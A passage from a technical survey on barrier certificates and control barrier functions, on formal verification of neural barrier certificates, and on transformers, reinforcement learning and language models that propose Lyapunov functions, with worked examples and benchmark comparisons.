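A Lyapunov function must decrease throughout its region, but the rate of decrease shrinks to zero at the equilibrium, where checking is hardest. Barrier certificates avoid this problem. They must satisfy three conditions, each on a different set: B ≥ 0 on the starting states, B < 0 on the unsafe states, and L_f B > 0 on the surface B = 0. No equilibrium can lie on that surface, because L_f B would be zero there. If the surface is bounded, L_f B has a positive minimum on it, so the checker can cover the whole surface without excluding any points.

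The user chooses the starting and unsafe sets, usually simple shapes such as boxes or balls, but the network determines the surface. The surface has no simple formula and moves whenever training changes the weights, so the checker has to locate it as well as test the flow across it.

### Why separating the two sets is not enough

The damped oscillator ẋ₁ = x₂, ẋ₂ = −x₁ − x₂ again serves as an example. The starting states form a disc of radius 0.1 around (0, 2), and every state with x₁ ≥ 1 is unsafe. The candidate B = 0.9 − x₁ is at least 0.8 on the disc and at most −0.1 on the unsafe set, so it meets both sign obligations. On the line x₁ = 0.9, however, its Lie derivative is −x₂, so B falls wherever the velocity is positive. The trajectory from (0, 2) crosses the line with positive velocity and peaks at x₁ ≈ 1.09, inside the unsafe set.

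If the starting states instead form a disc of radius 0.8 around the origin, the system is safe, because x₁² + x₂² never increases. The same B still separates the two sets and still fails the third obligation, at states such as (0.9, 1) that no trajectory from the disc reaches. Rejecting a candidate therefore does not show that the system is unsafe. The strict Lyapunov function found earlier for this oscillator supplies a valid certificate,

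B = 2.4 − 3x₁² − 2x₁x₂ − 2x₂².

This B is positive on the disc and at most −0.1 on the unsafe set. Its Lie derivative, 2x₁² + 2x₂², is at least 1.3 everywhere on the surface.

### Control barrier functions

A barrier certificate is for a system with fixed dynamics, including any controller. A control barrier function leaves the input open and requires only that a suitable one exists at each state. For a system ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, Vertovec and colleagues state the condition as

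max over admissible u of ∇B · (f + gu) + α(B) ≥ 0 wherever B ≥ 0,

where α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. On the surface, some admissible input must keep B from falling. Farther inside, B may fall, but the permitted rate shrinks as B approaches zero. While the system runs, a safety filter can take the input that an ordinary controller suggests and change it as little as possible to satisfy the inequality.

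For the system ẋ = x + u with u between −1 and 1, B = 0.81 − x² is a control barrier function, because at x = 0.9 the input u = −1 moves the state back inward. It is not a barrier certificate for the uncontrolled system, because with u = 0 the state moves away from the origin and B decreases where B = 0. The function B = 2.25 − x² is not a control barrier function, because at x = 1.5 the state moves outward at a rate of 0.5 even with u = −1.

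*Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions* (Zhang, Vorobeychik and colleagues, 2023) points out that checking B against only one controller can reject a good candidate. In this example, the controller u = −x/2 is too weak, so B = 0.81 − x² would fail the check.

The choice of α matters because the inequality is not strict. With α(B) = B, which Vertovec and colleagues use in all their experiments, B can shrink at most exponentially, so a trajectory that starts with B > 0 never reaches the surface. Their definition also allows choices of α that make the inequality too weak to keep trajectories from crossing the surface. For ẋ = 1 and B = −x³, the counterexample from the first section, α(B) = 3B^(2/3) satisfies the inequality wherever B ≥ 0, yet every trajectory crosses.

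### The first neural barriers

*Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, 2026) traces the usual procedure to Zhao and colleagues, who in 2020 trained a network on sampled states and then formally verified it over the whole state space. In 2021, Peruffo, Ahmed and Abate applied the counterexample-guided loop to barrier certificates. Fossil also implements this approach.

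Vertovec and colleagues note that SMT solvers handle larger networks poorly, and much of the later work replaces the solver. Some work instead changes the method for proposing candidate certificates. *Formal Safety Verification for Nonlinear Systems with Generative Barrier Certificate* (2026), for example, uses a fine-tuned language model to propose them.

### Trajectories that escape at a kink

A ReLU network is linear on each region of states that share a pattern of active neurons, but it has kinks where these regions meet. The gradient does not exist at a kink, so the Lie derivative does not exist there either. Kinks take up no volume, so random samples almost never land on one, but trajectories can still escape there.

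Zhang and colleagues' 2023 paper gives an example with the system

ẋ₁ = x₁ + u,  ẋ₂ = −x₁ + 5x₂,

no limit on u, and B = 1 − |x₁| − |x₂|, which is non-negative on a diamond. Along each edge of the diamond, u affects the rate of change of B, so a large enough input of the right sign makes B rise. At the top corner, (0, 1), x₂ increases at a rate of 5 whatever u is, and the state leaves the diamond. Just to the right of the corner, B rises only if u is below about −5. Just to the left, it rises only if u is above about 5. No single input satisfies both conditions, although a test that looks only at states with a gradient would accept B.

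The remedy is to use tangent cones instead of derivatives. The tangent cone at a state on the surface is the set of directions that, to first order, do not leave the region B ≥ 0. It is a half-space where the surface is flat, and at the top of the diamond it is a wedge of directions at least 45° below the horizontal. By Nagumo's theorem, trajectories cannot leave the region if and only if the velocity lies in the tangent cone at every state on the surface. The velocity at (0, 1) is (u, 5), which points upward, so no input brings it into the wedge.

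### Checking a ReLU barrier region by region

Zhang and colleagues turn this into a test for ReLU networks. At each state on the surface, at least one adjoining region must allow an admissible input that keeps the state in that region and keeps B from falling there. The algorithm uses interval and linear bounds to discard regions that cannot intersect the surface. It then solves an optimization problem for each remaining region and each place where several of them intersect.

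The amount of computation needed for verification depends largely on the number of regions on the surface, so *SEEV* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) trains the network to have fewer. A term in the loss groups training states that are close to the surface and to each other, and penalizes differences in which neurons are active within each group. The verifier then moves between neighbouring regions along the surface, checking sufficient conditions that are quick to compute before the exact ones. Any violation it finds is added to the training data.

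Ren, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates*, prove a simpler condition for fixed systems ẋ = f(x). For each region that contributes a full face of the surface, let w be the gradient of B on that region. Then w · f(x) must be non-negative at every state where the region meets the surface. The intersections need no separate test. If n regions meet at a state, the 2023 method may have to consider up to 2ⁿ − 1 combinations of them, while this condition involves at most n regions.

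Intersections need no test because f is continuous, so the velocity is almost the same on both sides of a kink. In the diamond example, any continuous controller fails the test on one of the two edges beside the top corner, since it cannot be below −5 on one side and above 5 on the other. This simplification does not directly apply to control barrier functions, because their test allows a different input on each edge.

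Ren and colleagues find the surface where B is zero by repeatedly halving the segment between a state where B is positive and one where it is negative. They then use linear programs to move from the first region on the surface to its neighbours, which reaches every region on the surface if the surface is connected. An optimizer searches each region for a state where B falls. If it finds one, the candidate is invalid. Otherwise dReal has to rule out such states, except for linear systems, where a linear program determines whether any exist.

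Ren and colleagues tested 24 networks on four systems. The times in their results are probably in seconds.

| System | States | Largest network (neurons) | Verified | Refuted | Longest time | Verified by the 2023 method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arch3 | 2 | 192 | 5 | 2 | 774 | 5 |
| Complex | 3 | 192 | 5 | 1 | 19,686 | 0 |
| Linear4d | 4 | 48 | 5 | 2 | 22,571 | 0 |
| Decay | 6 | 24 | 2 | 2 | 31,113 | 0 |

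Seven of the 24 trained networks were not barrier certificates, which shows why the formal check is needed. The 2023 method ran out of memory on six networks and gave no answer on thirteen. It accepted five, but those results hold only if the optimizer found the true minimum each time, and optimizers for nonlinear problems often stop at a local minimum. The comparison does not test the 2023 method's main advantage, its ability to handle systems with a free input.

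The new method also slows down quickly as the network grows. For the six-state system, a network with two layers of eight neurons took 348 seconds, and one with two layers of twelve took about 90 times as long.

Ren and colleagues describe their method as the first that can refute a ReLU barrier certificate. SEEV also returns counterexamples, but Ren and colleagues argue that earlier methods test conditions that are sufficient but not necessary, so a candidate that fails them may still be valid.

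### Linear bounds for smooth networks

Vertovec and colleagues use tanh networks in their experiments to avoid kinks. Their verifier bounds B, its gradient and the dynamics above and below with linear functions (see "Checking neural candidates with SMT solvers and bound propagation"). The control term is linear in u, so the best input lies at one end of its permitted range.

The verifier divides the state space into simplices (triangles in two dimensions, tetrahedra in three) instead of boxes. Splitting boxes works poorly here because the derivative condition usually depends on several coordinates together. If the bounds on a simplex are inconclusive, the verifier cuts it across its longest edge. Most cuts occur where B or the derivative condition is close to zero.

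The method verified one network for each of six systems with two to four states. On two networks with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, it took 1.7 and 5.8 seconds, compared with 635 and 1,820 seconds for dReal. dReal timed out on two others, including a network with hidden layers of 128, 256 and 128 neurons that the method verified with linear bounds in 145 seconds. The slowest check took 36 minutes and examined three million simplices for a network with only 128 hidden neurons, so network size is a poor guide to verification time. All six candidates were valid, so the results do not show how quickly the method refutes an invalid one.

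These certificates also depend on the box that represents the state space. The verifier checks that B is negative at unsafe states within the box, but not that it is negative along the box's edges. In one benchmark, a cart balances a pole and must not roll too far, and the box limits the pole's angle to 30° either way. If the pole falls past 30°, the state leaves the box. Unless the trained B happens to be negative along those edges, the certificate covers only trajectories that stay inside the box.

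### Training on whole sets

Kranzlmüller and colleagues combine training and verification in one procedure. At each training step, their program computes guaranteed bounds on B over the entire starting and unsafe sets. It then splits the state space, discards the pieces where the bounds show that B cannot be zero, and bounds the Lie derivative on the rest. The loss is the total amount by which these bounds fall short of the three obligations, so a loss of zero proves that all three hold at every state.

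The certified training in the previous section also uses bounds as its loss, but it works on a fixed region and leaves the final proof to α,β-CROWN. Here the surface moves with the weights, so the program has to enclose it again at every step. No separate verifier runs afterwards, so the code that computes the bounds has to be sound, but the optimizer does not.

The proof applies only to the exact weights for which the program computed the loss. As printed, the algorithm updates the weights once more after the loss reaches zero and then returns them. In plain gradient descent, that update changes nothing because the gradient is zero. The experiments used Adam, an optimizer that keeps momentum from earlier steps, so the last update can still change the weights. A sound implementation has to return the weights from before that update or check the new ones.

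Kranzlmüller and colleagues tested set-based training on 13 problems with two to nine states, starting from ten random networks for each, and found a valid certificate every time. On an eight-state linear system, set-based training took 1.0 second on average. Fossil took 47.7 seconds and succeeded in eight runs out of ten. PRoTECT, a sum-of-squares tool, took 67.8 seconds and always succeeded. They call Fossil "consistently slower", but in their results Fossil was faster on four of the 13 problems. On one of these, a two-state system with an exponential term, Fossil took 0.1 seconds and set-based training took 19 seconds.

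The results in higher dimensions are less impressive than they look. For every system with more than three states, the "network" was a single linear layer, so B was just a weighted sum of the coordinates plus a constant. The nine-state problem is easy enough to solve by hand. All coordinates lie between −0.3 and 0.3, x₁ increases at a rate of at least 0.976, and x₂ changes at the rate x₃, which is never below −0.3. Starting states have x₁ ≥ −0.3 and x₂ ≥ −0.2, while unsafe states have x₁ ≤ −0.15 and x₂ ≤ −0.25. These facts are enough to show that

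B = 0.32x₁ + x₂ + 0.296

is a barrier certificate. It is non-negative on the starting set, at most −0.002 on the unsafe set, and increasing throughout the box. The other seven coordinates do not appear in it.

Networks with hidden layers were less reliable on a four-state linear system, where Kranzlmüller and colleagues compared three architectures using four settings for splitting the state space. The single linear layer always succeeded. One hidden layer succeeded in 40 to 90 percent of runs, depending on the setting, and two hidden layers in 30 to 50 percent. But the system with the exponential term needed hidden layers, as the single layer never succeeded on it. With two hidden layers, the success rate on that system ranged from zero to 90 percent, and only the settings with finer splitting worked.

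Finer splitting takes a lot of computation in high dimensions. Kranzlmüller and colleagues describe the computation for a training step as polynomial, but their formula includes the number of pieces that cover the surface, which can grow exponentially with the dimension. Cutting each of nine coordinates into four parts would give 262,144 pieces, and their nine-state experiment split only two coordinates at a time. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) reaches thousands of states by restricting the method to systems that preserve an ordering of their states ("Where the method stops scaling").

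## A transformer trained to write Lyapunov functions

The neural methods described so far train a new network for each system and use it as the candidate Lyapunov function V. Alfarano and colleagues instead trained a single transformer, on about a million examples, to translate a system's equations into a formula for V. The trained model generates candidates for new systems in seconds, without further training, and a person can read each formula and check it by hand.

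The goal is a global Lyapunov function in the non-strict sense, with L_f V ≤ 0, so V alone proves stability but not convergence. For example, the model proposed

V = 10x₁² + 2x₁x₂² + 3x₂⁴ + 6x₂²

for the system ẋ₁ = 2x₂², ẋ₂ = −10x₂. The Lie derivative is −116x₂⁴ − 120x₂², so V is valid. But every state with x₂ = 0 is an equilibrium, and the trajectory from (0, 1) converges to (0.1, 0), not to the origin.

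### Equations as sequences of symbols

The model processes formulas in prefix notation, which puts each operator before its arguments and so needs no brackets. For example, cos(2.1x₁)·(x₂ + 2) becomes ×, cos, ×, 2.1, x₁, +, x₂, 2. An integer becomes a sign followed by digits in base 1000, so 1024 is +, 1, 24. The input lists the formulas for ẋ₁, ẋ₂ and so on, and the output is a single formula for V. The main model has 8 layers, and training took 12 to 15 hours on eight GPUs.

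A stable system has many Lyapunov functions, so comparing the model's output with the one in the test set would reject many correct answers. Instead, a checker has to determine whether the output is a Lyapunov function for the system.

In most tests the model produces 50 candidates by beam search, which builds formulas one symbol at a time and keeps the 50 most probable partial formulas at each step. A system counts as solved if any of the 50 passes the check. In *Discovering Lyapunov functions with transformers*, a 2023 workshop paper by Alfarano, Charton and Hayat, the best model solved 38.6 percent of one test set with a single candidate and 83.1 percent with 50.

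### Drawing V first

Training requires many pairs of a system f and a valid Lyapunov function V. Starting from f doesn't work in general, because most random systems are unstable and nobody has a general method for finding V. Backward generation starts from the solution V and constructs a system f to match. Lample and Charton used this approach for symbolic integration in 2019, and *FISolver* (2026) applies it to first integrals, which are quantities that stay constant along trajectories.

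The generator builds each system in five steps:

1. Draw a random V that is zero at the origin, positive elsewhere and unbounded. For polynomial systems, V is a positive definite quadratic form in powers of the variables, such as 2x₁² + 2x₁x₂² + 3x₂⁴, plus squares of random polynomials.
2. Compute the gradient ∇V and start from f = −∇V, whose Lie derivative is −‖∇V‖².
3. Multiply each component of −∇V by the square of a random function hᵢ. Some of the hᵢ may be zero.
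4. Add vectors orthogonal to ∇V, each multiplied by a random function g. To make such a vector, pick two coordinates i and j, put ∂V/∂xⱼ in place i and −∂V/∂xᵢ in place j, and fill the other places with zeros.
5. Expand and simplify the equations.

The vectors from step 4 contribute nothing to the Lie derivative, which is therefore

L_f V = −Σᵢ hᵢ²(∂V/∂xᵢ)² ≤ 0.

As a small example, take V = x₁² + 2x₂², with gradient (2x₁, 4x₂). Choose h₁ = 1, h₂ = x₂ and g = x₁. The orthogonal vector is (4x₂, −2x₁), and the resulting system is

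ẋ₁ = −2x₁ + 4x₁x₂,  ẋ₂ = −2x₁² − 4x₂³.

The Lie derivative of V = x₁² + 2x₂² is −4x₁² − 16x₂⁴. The model receives only the two equations and has to produce a valid V. Among functions of the form x₁² + c·x₂², only c = 2 works globally, because for any other c the terms in x₁²x₂ do not cancel and V increases at some states far from the origin.

The construction can cover a very wide class of systems, because any f with L_f V ≤ 0 is the sum of a part along ∇V and a part orthogonal to it. Alfarano and colleagues generated a million polynomial systems with two to five equations in 210 processor-hours, or less than a second of processor time each. They also generated a million non-polynomial systems, with terms such as 3cos(x₁) + 2x₁e^(x₂).

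The non-polynomial generator can also multiply V by a function from a list of functions meant to be positive. As printed, the default list includes 1 + cos x, which is zero at x = π. The product (x₁² + x₂²)(1 + cos(x₁²)), for example, is zero wherever x₁² = π, so a training pair with this V would be wrong. The error would not affect any later proof, because the checker tests the model's outputs separately.

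The generator creates up to five systems from each V, which helps the model generalize. With one system per V, the model solved 58 percent of a test set from a different generator. With five it solved 73 percent, and with 25 it solved 76 percent. The rate fell to 68 percent at 100 systems per V, perhaps because a training set of fixed size then contains too few different Lyapunov functions.

### Shortcuts and remaining bias

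A model trained on backward data might learn to reverse the generator instead of learning to find Lyapunov functions. For example, training data for a model that finds the roots of polynomials is easy to generate by multiplying factors together. But if the input is left as (x − 2)(x − 5)(x − 7), the model can simply copy the roots from it. Step 5 expands the equations to prevent this kind of shortcut, just as expanding the polynomial to x³ − 14x² + 59x − 70 means the roots can no longer be read directly from the input.

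Alfarano and colleagues removed several other shortcuts. If the generator stopped at f = −∇V, the model could recover V by integrating the equations, which is a much easier problem. Scaling the orthogonal vectors to length 1, as is usual, would also reveal too much about V, because it would leave the length of the gradient in the equations as a divisor. In the example above, this is √(4x₁² + 16x₂²). The vectors in step 4 avoid the division and still cover every direction orthogonal to ∇V, which is important because a model trained on less varied systems would generalize poorly.

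The degrees of the terms in f can also be a clue, because squaring hᵢ doubles its degree, and the terms of highest degree would then often come from the part of f that contains the gradient. For polynomial systems, the generator therefore limits each hᵢ to half the maximum degree of the g's and correspondingly small coefficients.

Even with these measures, nobody can guarantee that the equations contain no other trace of V, as Charton (2024) acknowledges in *Discovering global Lyapunov functions*, the slides for a talk about the work. Backward generation also produces a different mix of problems from the ones people want to solve, and it may favour easier ones.

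One such bias follows from the formula for L_f V. In the polynomial data, both V and −L_f V are sums of squares by construction, so every system has a Lyapunov function that a sum-of-squares (SOS) checker can in principle accept. The data therefore exclude stable systems that have no polynomial Lyapunov function and those whose polynomial Lyapunov functions all fail the SOS test.

### Forward data and a looser "barrier function"

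Alfarano and colleagues also generated data in the forward direction for small polynomial systems. They drew random systems with two or three equations, ran an SOS solver on each, and kept those for which it found a suitable function. This gave 100,000 systems with Lyapunov functions and 300,000 with what they call barrier functions. The forward data took about two to three minutes of processor time per system, at least 150 times as much as the backward polynomial data.

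Their "barrier function" is not a barrier certificate, since it involves no starting set and no unsafe set. It is a V that meets the conditions for a global Lyapunov function except that it may be zero away from the origin. Its sublevel sets are still bounded and invariant, so trajectories cannot go to infinity, but the origin may be unstable. Consider the system

ẋ₁ = (x₁² + x₂²)(1 − x₂),  ẋ₂ = (x₁² + x₂²)x₁

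with V = (x₁² + x₂² − 2x₂)². V never changes along a trajectory, because every trajectory follows a circle around (0, 1). One of these circles passes through the origin, and V is zero on all of it. A state on that circle just to the right of the origin moves away and travels almost all the way around, so the origin is unstable.

### Accuracy on held-out and forward systems

The table gives the percentage of systems solved when each system gets 50 candidates. Rows show the training data and columns show the test sets. The last column is a separate set of 1,500 polynomial systems that SOSTOOLS can solve. For the forward barrier set, a barrier function in the looser sense counts as a solution.

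| Training data | Backward polynomial | Forward Lyapunov | Forward barrier | SOSTOOLS-solvable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backward polynomial | 100 | 73 | 35 | 54 |
| Backward non-polynomial | – | 75 | 24 | – |
| Backward polynomial + 300 barrier examples | 99 | 83 | 89 | 84 |
| Forward barrier | 15 | 93 | 98 | 80 |
| Forward Lyapunov | 10 | 88 | 28 | 53 |

With a single candidate, the backward polynomial model still solved 99 percent of held-out systems from its own generator. The non-polynomial model solved 77 percent of its held-out systems with one candidate and 87 percent with 50. Charton says that high accuracy on backward test sets "proves nothing", because the model might be exploiting a flaw in the generator.

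The 73 percent on forward Lyapunov systems is better evidence. An SOS solver found their Lyapunov functions, so learning to reverse the backward generator would not help the model. However, the result covers only small polynomial systems, and no existing solver could supply a comparable test for non-polynomial ones.

Adding 300 barrier examples to the million backward ones raised accuracy from 54 to 84 percent on the SOSTOOLS-solvable set. (One passage of the paper gives the number as 500.) Generating 300 examples would take only about ten hours of processor time at the average rate for forward data. Even 30 examples raised accuracy on the forward barrier set from 35 to 61 percent.

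The model trained only on forward barrier data did nearly as well on the SOSTOOLS-solvable set and better on the forward Lyapunov set. But it solved just 15 percent of the backward systems, and its training data took 9,670 processor-hours to generate. The mixture gives good results on all four sets and takes a small fraction of that processor time to generate.

### Comparisons with solvers, other networks and students

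SOSTOOLS solves 100 percent of the systems on which the transformer scored 84 percent, but it does so by construction, so that test set favours SOSTOOLS. The backward polynomial set favours the mixture model, which was trained on data from the same generator. The mixture model solved 99 percent of that set, while findlyap, a Python version of the SOSTOOLS search written by Alfarano and colleagues, solved 15 percent.

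Every system in the backward polynomial set has an SOS solution, so findlyap's failures there must come from its search, for example from limits on time, degree or numerical precision. It also timed out after four hours on the two-equation system at the start of this section, although the transformer found a V of degree four for it. In a later re-test in *SLyM* (Fu, Li and You, 2026), SOSTOOLS solved nearly twice as many polynomial systems as findlyap, and also more than the transformer (details in "Reinforcement learning and language models as proposers").

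The neural tools Fossil 2.0, ANLC and LyZNet solved 32, 30 and 46 percent of the SOSTOOLS-solvable set, respectively. This comparison is not quite fair either, because these tools search for a V that is valid on a bounded region, and some also search for a controller.

The transformer is much faster than findlyap. On random polynomial systems, producing and checking 50 candidates took 13.9 seconds on average, while findlyap took 935 seconds with a limit of 40 minutes per system.

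To compare the model with humans, Alfarano and colleagues gave 75 of the SOSTOOLS-solvable systems to 25 first-year master's students in mathematics who were taking a course on the subject. Each student had 30 minutes for three systems. Together they solved seven of the 75 (9.33 percent). This shows that the problems are hard for trained students with ten minutes for each, but it is weak evidence of how researchers would do with more time. The comparison is also uneven because the model had 50 attempts at each system.

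### Random systems

The most neutral test uses random systems that nobody has solved beforehand. Alfarano and colleagues drew 100,000 systems of each of three types and discarded those whose linear approximation at the origin proves instability. The table gives the percentage of the remaining systems that each method solved. The transformer figures are for the best model on each set, and both models had 300 barrier examples in their training data.

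| Systems | Number tested | findlyap | LyZNet | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial, 2–3 equations | 65,215 | 1.1 | 4.3 | 11.8 |
| Polynomial, 2–5 equations | 60,412 | 0.7 | 2.1 | 10.1 |
| Non-polynomial, 2–3 equations | 19,746 | – | 3.5 | 12.7 |

The highest achievable percentages are unknown, because many of the systems have no global Lyapunov function. For example, ẋ = x² passes the filter because its linear approximation is zero, but the state diverges from any positive start. The earlier example ẋ = −x + x³ also passes, because it is stable near the origin, though not globally. Nobody knows how many such systems the test sets contain. If only 12 percent of the small polynomial systems have a Lyapunov function, the transformer finds nearly all of them, but if 60 percent do, it misses most. Charton also says there is no way to know how good the result is.

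The test is still useful for comparing methods. The transformer solved 10.1 percent of the polynomial systems with up to five equations, while LyZNet, the best of the alternatives, solved 2.1 percent. Live Science's *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems* reported that mathematicians were less impressed by this improvement than the early headlines suggested.

The added barrier examples appear to account for most of the success. Alfarano and colleagues trained a smaller transformer on different mixtures of data. Trained on backward polynomial data alone, it solved only 2.3 percent of the random systems with two or three equations and 1.6 percent of those with up to five, fewer than LyZNet solved. When barrier examples made up 0.1 percent of the training data, the rates rose to 9.2 and 6.4 percent. The same proportion of forward Lyapunov examples raised them only to 2.9 and 1.7 percent.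 The model trained only on forward barrier data reached 11.7 and 8.0 percent. A model trained on backward data alone can therefore reach 70 percent accuracy on SOS-solvable systems and still do poorly on random ones.

### Training on checked predictions

Each random system that the model solves yields a new pair of f and V, which can be added to the training data. This method, called expert iteration, uses the candidates that a checker accepts, unlike counterexample-guided training, which uses rejected ones. Alfarano and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 1,000 checked predictions for polynomial systems. Its success rate on newly generated random systems rose from 11.7 to 13.5 percent for those with two or three equations and from 9.6 to 11.9 percent for those with up to five. Accuracy on the forward sets barely changed.

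Using 5,000 predictions did not further improve accuracy on random systems and reduced it on the forward Lyapunov set from 84 to 72 percent. The new examples all come from systems the model could already solve, so they may narrow the range of functions it proposes. Retraining from scratch with 2,000 of these predictions in the mixture helped less than fine-tuning, giving 12.1 and 10.0 percent.

### How far the checks reach

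For polynomial systems, the SOS test covers the whole state space, so an accepted V supports a claim of global stability. A strict proof would also need the conversion to exact numbers described in "Checking polynomial candidates with sums of squares".

The checkers timed out on 4.7 to 17.4 percent of functions known to be correct, so the reported accuracies may be too low.

The evidence for non-polynomial systems is weaker. The 12.7 percent comes from shgo, a numerical optimizer that searches for states where V breaks the conditions. It can miss violations, so it is not a sound checker. With dReal, the rate was 8.3 percent. Alfarano and colleagues describe the two kinds of checker as similar and attribute most of the difference to timeouts. That fits the polynomial results, where dReal lowered the rates only from 11.8 to 11.1 percent and from 10.1 to 8.7 percent. For non-polynomial systems,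 though, dReal left about a third of the solutions unconfirmed.

dReal confirmed 92.2 percent of the model's solutions for random systems within two hours, timed out on 5.8 percent and classed 2.0 percent as incorrect. Some of that 2.0 percent may be valid, because a "δ-satisfiable" answer doesn't prove that V violates the original conditions.

Even dReal's confirmation covers only a ball around the origin, because its method needs a bounded domain. For example, the system ẋ = −9x + xeˣ with V = x² has the Lie derivative 2x²(eˣ − 9), which is negative for every nonzero x below ln 9, or about 2.2. A check on the interval from −2 to 2 would find no violation, but every trajectory that starts above ln 9 goes to infinity, so V is only a local Lyapunov function. The checks therefore do not prove the global claim for any of the non-polynomial systems.

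V is an explicit formula, so someone can still prove that claim by hand for a particular system. One of Alfarano and colleagues' models proposed V = ln(1 + 5x₁²) + x₂² for the system ẋ₁ = −x₁ + x₁x₂, ẋ₂ = −x₂, which is known to have no polynomial Lyapunov function. They proved the claim by hand for this V. They give such proofs for only a few examples, whereas 12.7 percent of the non-polynomial test set is about 2,500 systems.

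## Reinforcement learning and language models as proposers

The transformer of Alfarano and colleagues proposes a single batch of 50 formulas for each system. If the checker rejects them all, the rejections do not affect what the transformer proposes next. Newer proposers use the checker's results. Reinforcement learning turns these results into a reward that adjusts the proposer's weights. SLyM searches for formulas that pass the check for systems where its language model failed, then trains the model on them. Loops built around general language models add the checker's counterexamples to the next prompt.

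### A reward from a falsifier

In *Analytical Lyapunov Function Discovery*, Zou, Feng and colleagues (2025) train a transformer from random weights for each system. This requires no solved examples, so they don't need backward generation. They search for local Lyapunov functions because many engineering systems are stable only locally.

In each round, the transformer reads the equations and samples a batch of formulas built from the state variables, +, −, ×, sin and cos. The program subtracts V(0) from each formula so that it is zero at the origin. A falsifier, a program that looks for violations, uses the optimizer shgo to find the lowest points of V and of −L_f V and then samples states around them. Any violating states join the training set. The reward for a formula is

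R = 1/(1 + risk),

where the risk is the Lyapunov risk on the training set. A formula with no violations earns 1. A formula that omits a state variable earns 0, which excludes the constant V = 0.

A formula is a sequence of discrete symbols, so the learner cannot differentiate the reward with respect to the transformer's weights. Policy-gradient methods instead raise the probability of symbols that led to high rewards. They usually maximize the average reward, which is the wrong goal when one valid formula is enough. Suppose a valid Lyapunov function earns a reward of 1. One proposer always earns 0.8, while another earns 1 in a tenth of its attempts and 0.2 in the rest. The first has the higher average, 0.8 against 0.28, but it never finds a Lyapunov function.

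Zou and colleagues therefore use a risk-seeking policy gradient, which learns only from the best-scoring fraction α of each batch. On a three-state system with sines and cosines, two thirds of the runs succeeded with α = 0.1, one third with α = 0.5, and none with α = 1, which is the ordinary policy gradient. These runs left out the method's genetic programming step, which mutates and recombines the sampled formulas. In the full method, the transformer then learns to imitate the best results.

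The choice of falsifier also affects training. Searching for the worst violations improves the formulas quickly but can make training unstable. Random sampling gives smoother rewards but finds fewer violations, so the method uses both. Neither search is sound, so dReal makes the final check outside a ball of radius 0.05 around the origin.

### Short formulas in up to ten dimensions

The table lists some of the systems that Zou and colleagues tested, with five runs for each.

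| System | States | Search time | dReal check | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 288 s | 1 ms | 5 |
| System with sines and cosines | 3 | 157 s | 1 ms | 5 |
| Power system with lossy lines | 4 | 3,632 s | 621 s | 5 |
| Polynomial system | 6 | 1,667 s | 7 ms | 5 |
| Quadrotor | 6 | 3,218 s | 1 ms | 4 |
| Synthetic system | 9 | 27,047 s | 6.6 s | 3 |
| Polynomial system | 10 | 64,223 s | 2 ms | 3 |

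Most of the checks take milliseconds, whereas Zou and colleagues report that networks with fewer than 15 neurons per layer may take hours. The six-state polynomial system shows why short formulas are so much easier. Its equations are

ẋ₁ = −x₁ + 0.5x₂ − 0.1x₅²,  ẋ₂ = −0.5x₁ − x₂,
ẋ₃ = −x₃ + 0.5x₄ − 0.1x₁²,  ẋ₄ = −0.5x₃ − x₄,
ẋ₅ = −x₅ + 0.5x₆,  ẋ₆ = −0.5x₅ − x₆ + 0.1x₂²,

with every coordinate between −1 and 1. The transformer found V = x₁² + … + x₆². In the Lie derivative, the terms that come from the coefficients ±0.5 cancel, which leaves

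L_f V = −2V − 0.2x₁x₅² − 0.2x₁²x₃ + 0.2x₂²x₆.

The last three terms add up to at most 0.2V in the box, so L_f V ≤ −1.8V.

But this system is an easy test. Its linear part satisfies AᵀP + PA = −2I with P equal to the identity matrix I, so the standard method for linear systems gives the same V immediately, while the transformer took 28 minutes. For the quadrotor and the ten-state system, V is again the sum of the squared coordinates, and finding it for the ten-state system took almost 18 hours. The experiments therefore show that the search can reach ten dimensions when a very simple formula works, but they provide little evidence about systems that need a complicated one.

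Fossil and ANLC solved none of the six- and eight-state systems within five hours, while the reinforcement learner succeeded in 80 percent of its runs. SOSTOOLS solved the two- and three-state polynomial systems in about a second but failed on the larger ones because restricting the claim to a region made the semidefinite program too big.

The power system gave the most original result,

V = ω₁² + ω₂² + (ω₂ − sin δ₁ + sin δ₂)²,

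where δ₁ and δ₂ are angles and ω₁ and ω₂ are frequencies. Zou and colleagues believe that this and a similar formula are the first analytical Lyapunov functions for a two-bus system with lossy lines. They state the claim for a four-dimensional box, but V is zero at some states in that box other than the origin, such as δ₁ = δ₂ = 0.5 with both frequencies zero. As Cao and colleagues explain, the angles in these coordinates always sum to zero, so the system never reaches such a state and really has three dimensions. V is positive away from the origin only under that constraint, which the formula given to a checker therefore has to include.

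The Lyapunov function for the three-state system has the Lie derivative −2x₂² − x₃ sin 2x₃, which is zero at (1, 0, 0). dReal therefore cannot have proved the strict decrease that Zou and colleagues describe as their final check. They also give a LaSalle argument that does prove asymptotic stability for this system.

When Cao and colleagues reran the method on seven systems with a limit of 40 minutes each, it verified only one. The original runs took longer than 40 minutes on five of the eleven systems in the main results, so the limit may explain part of the difference. The risk-seeking gradient comes from symbolic regression, a family of methods that search for formulas to fit data. *A constrained symbolic regression approach for Lyapunov function discovery* (2026) also uses symbolic regression to find Lyapunov functions.

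### Terms from a language model, coefficients from a solver

A proposer that writes a complete formula must choose both the terms and the coefficients. Fu and colleagues separate these two tasks in SLyM. A language model chooses terms b₁, …, b_m, and a convex program finds the coefficients in V = c₁b₁ + … + c_m b_m. As in the oscillator example, each sampled state imposes linear inequalities on the coefficients, but the convex program uses all the samples at once.

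The system ẋ₁ = x₂, ẋ₂ = −x₁ + x₁³/3 − x₂ shows how much depends on the terms. No function of the form a·x₁² + c·x₂² is a Lyapunov function for it, whatever the coefficients. With the term x₁x₂ added, SLyM found V = x₁² + x₁x₂ + x₂², whose Lie derivative is

−x₁² − x₁x₂ − x₂² + x₁⁴/3 + (2/3)x₁³x₂.

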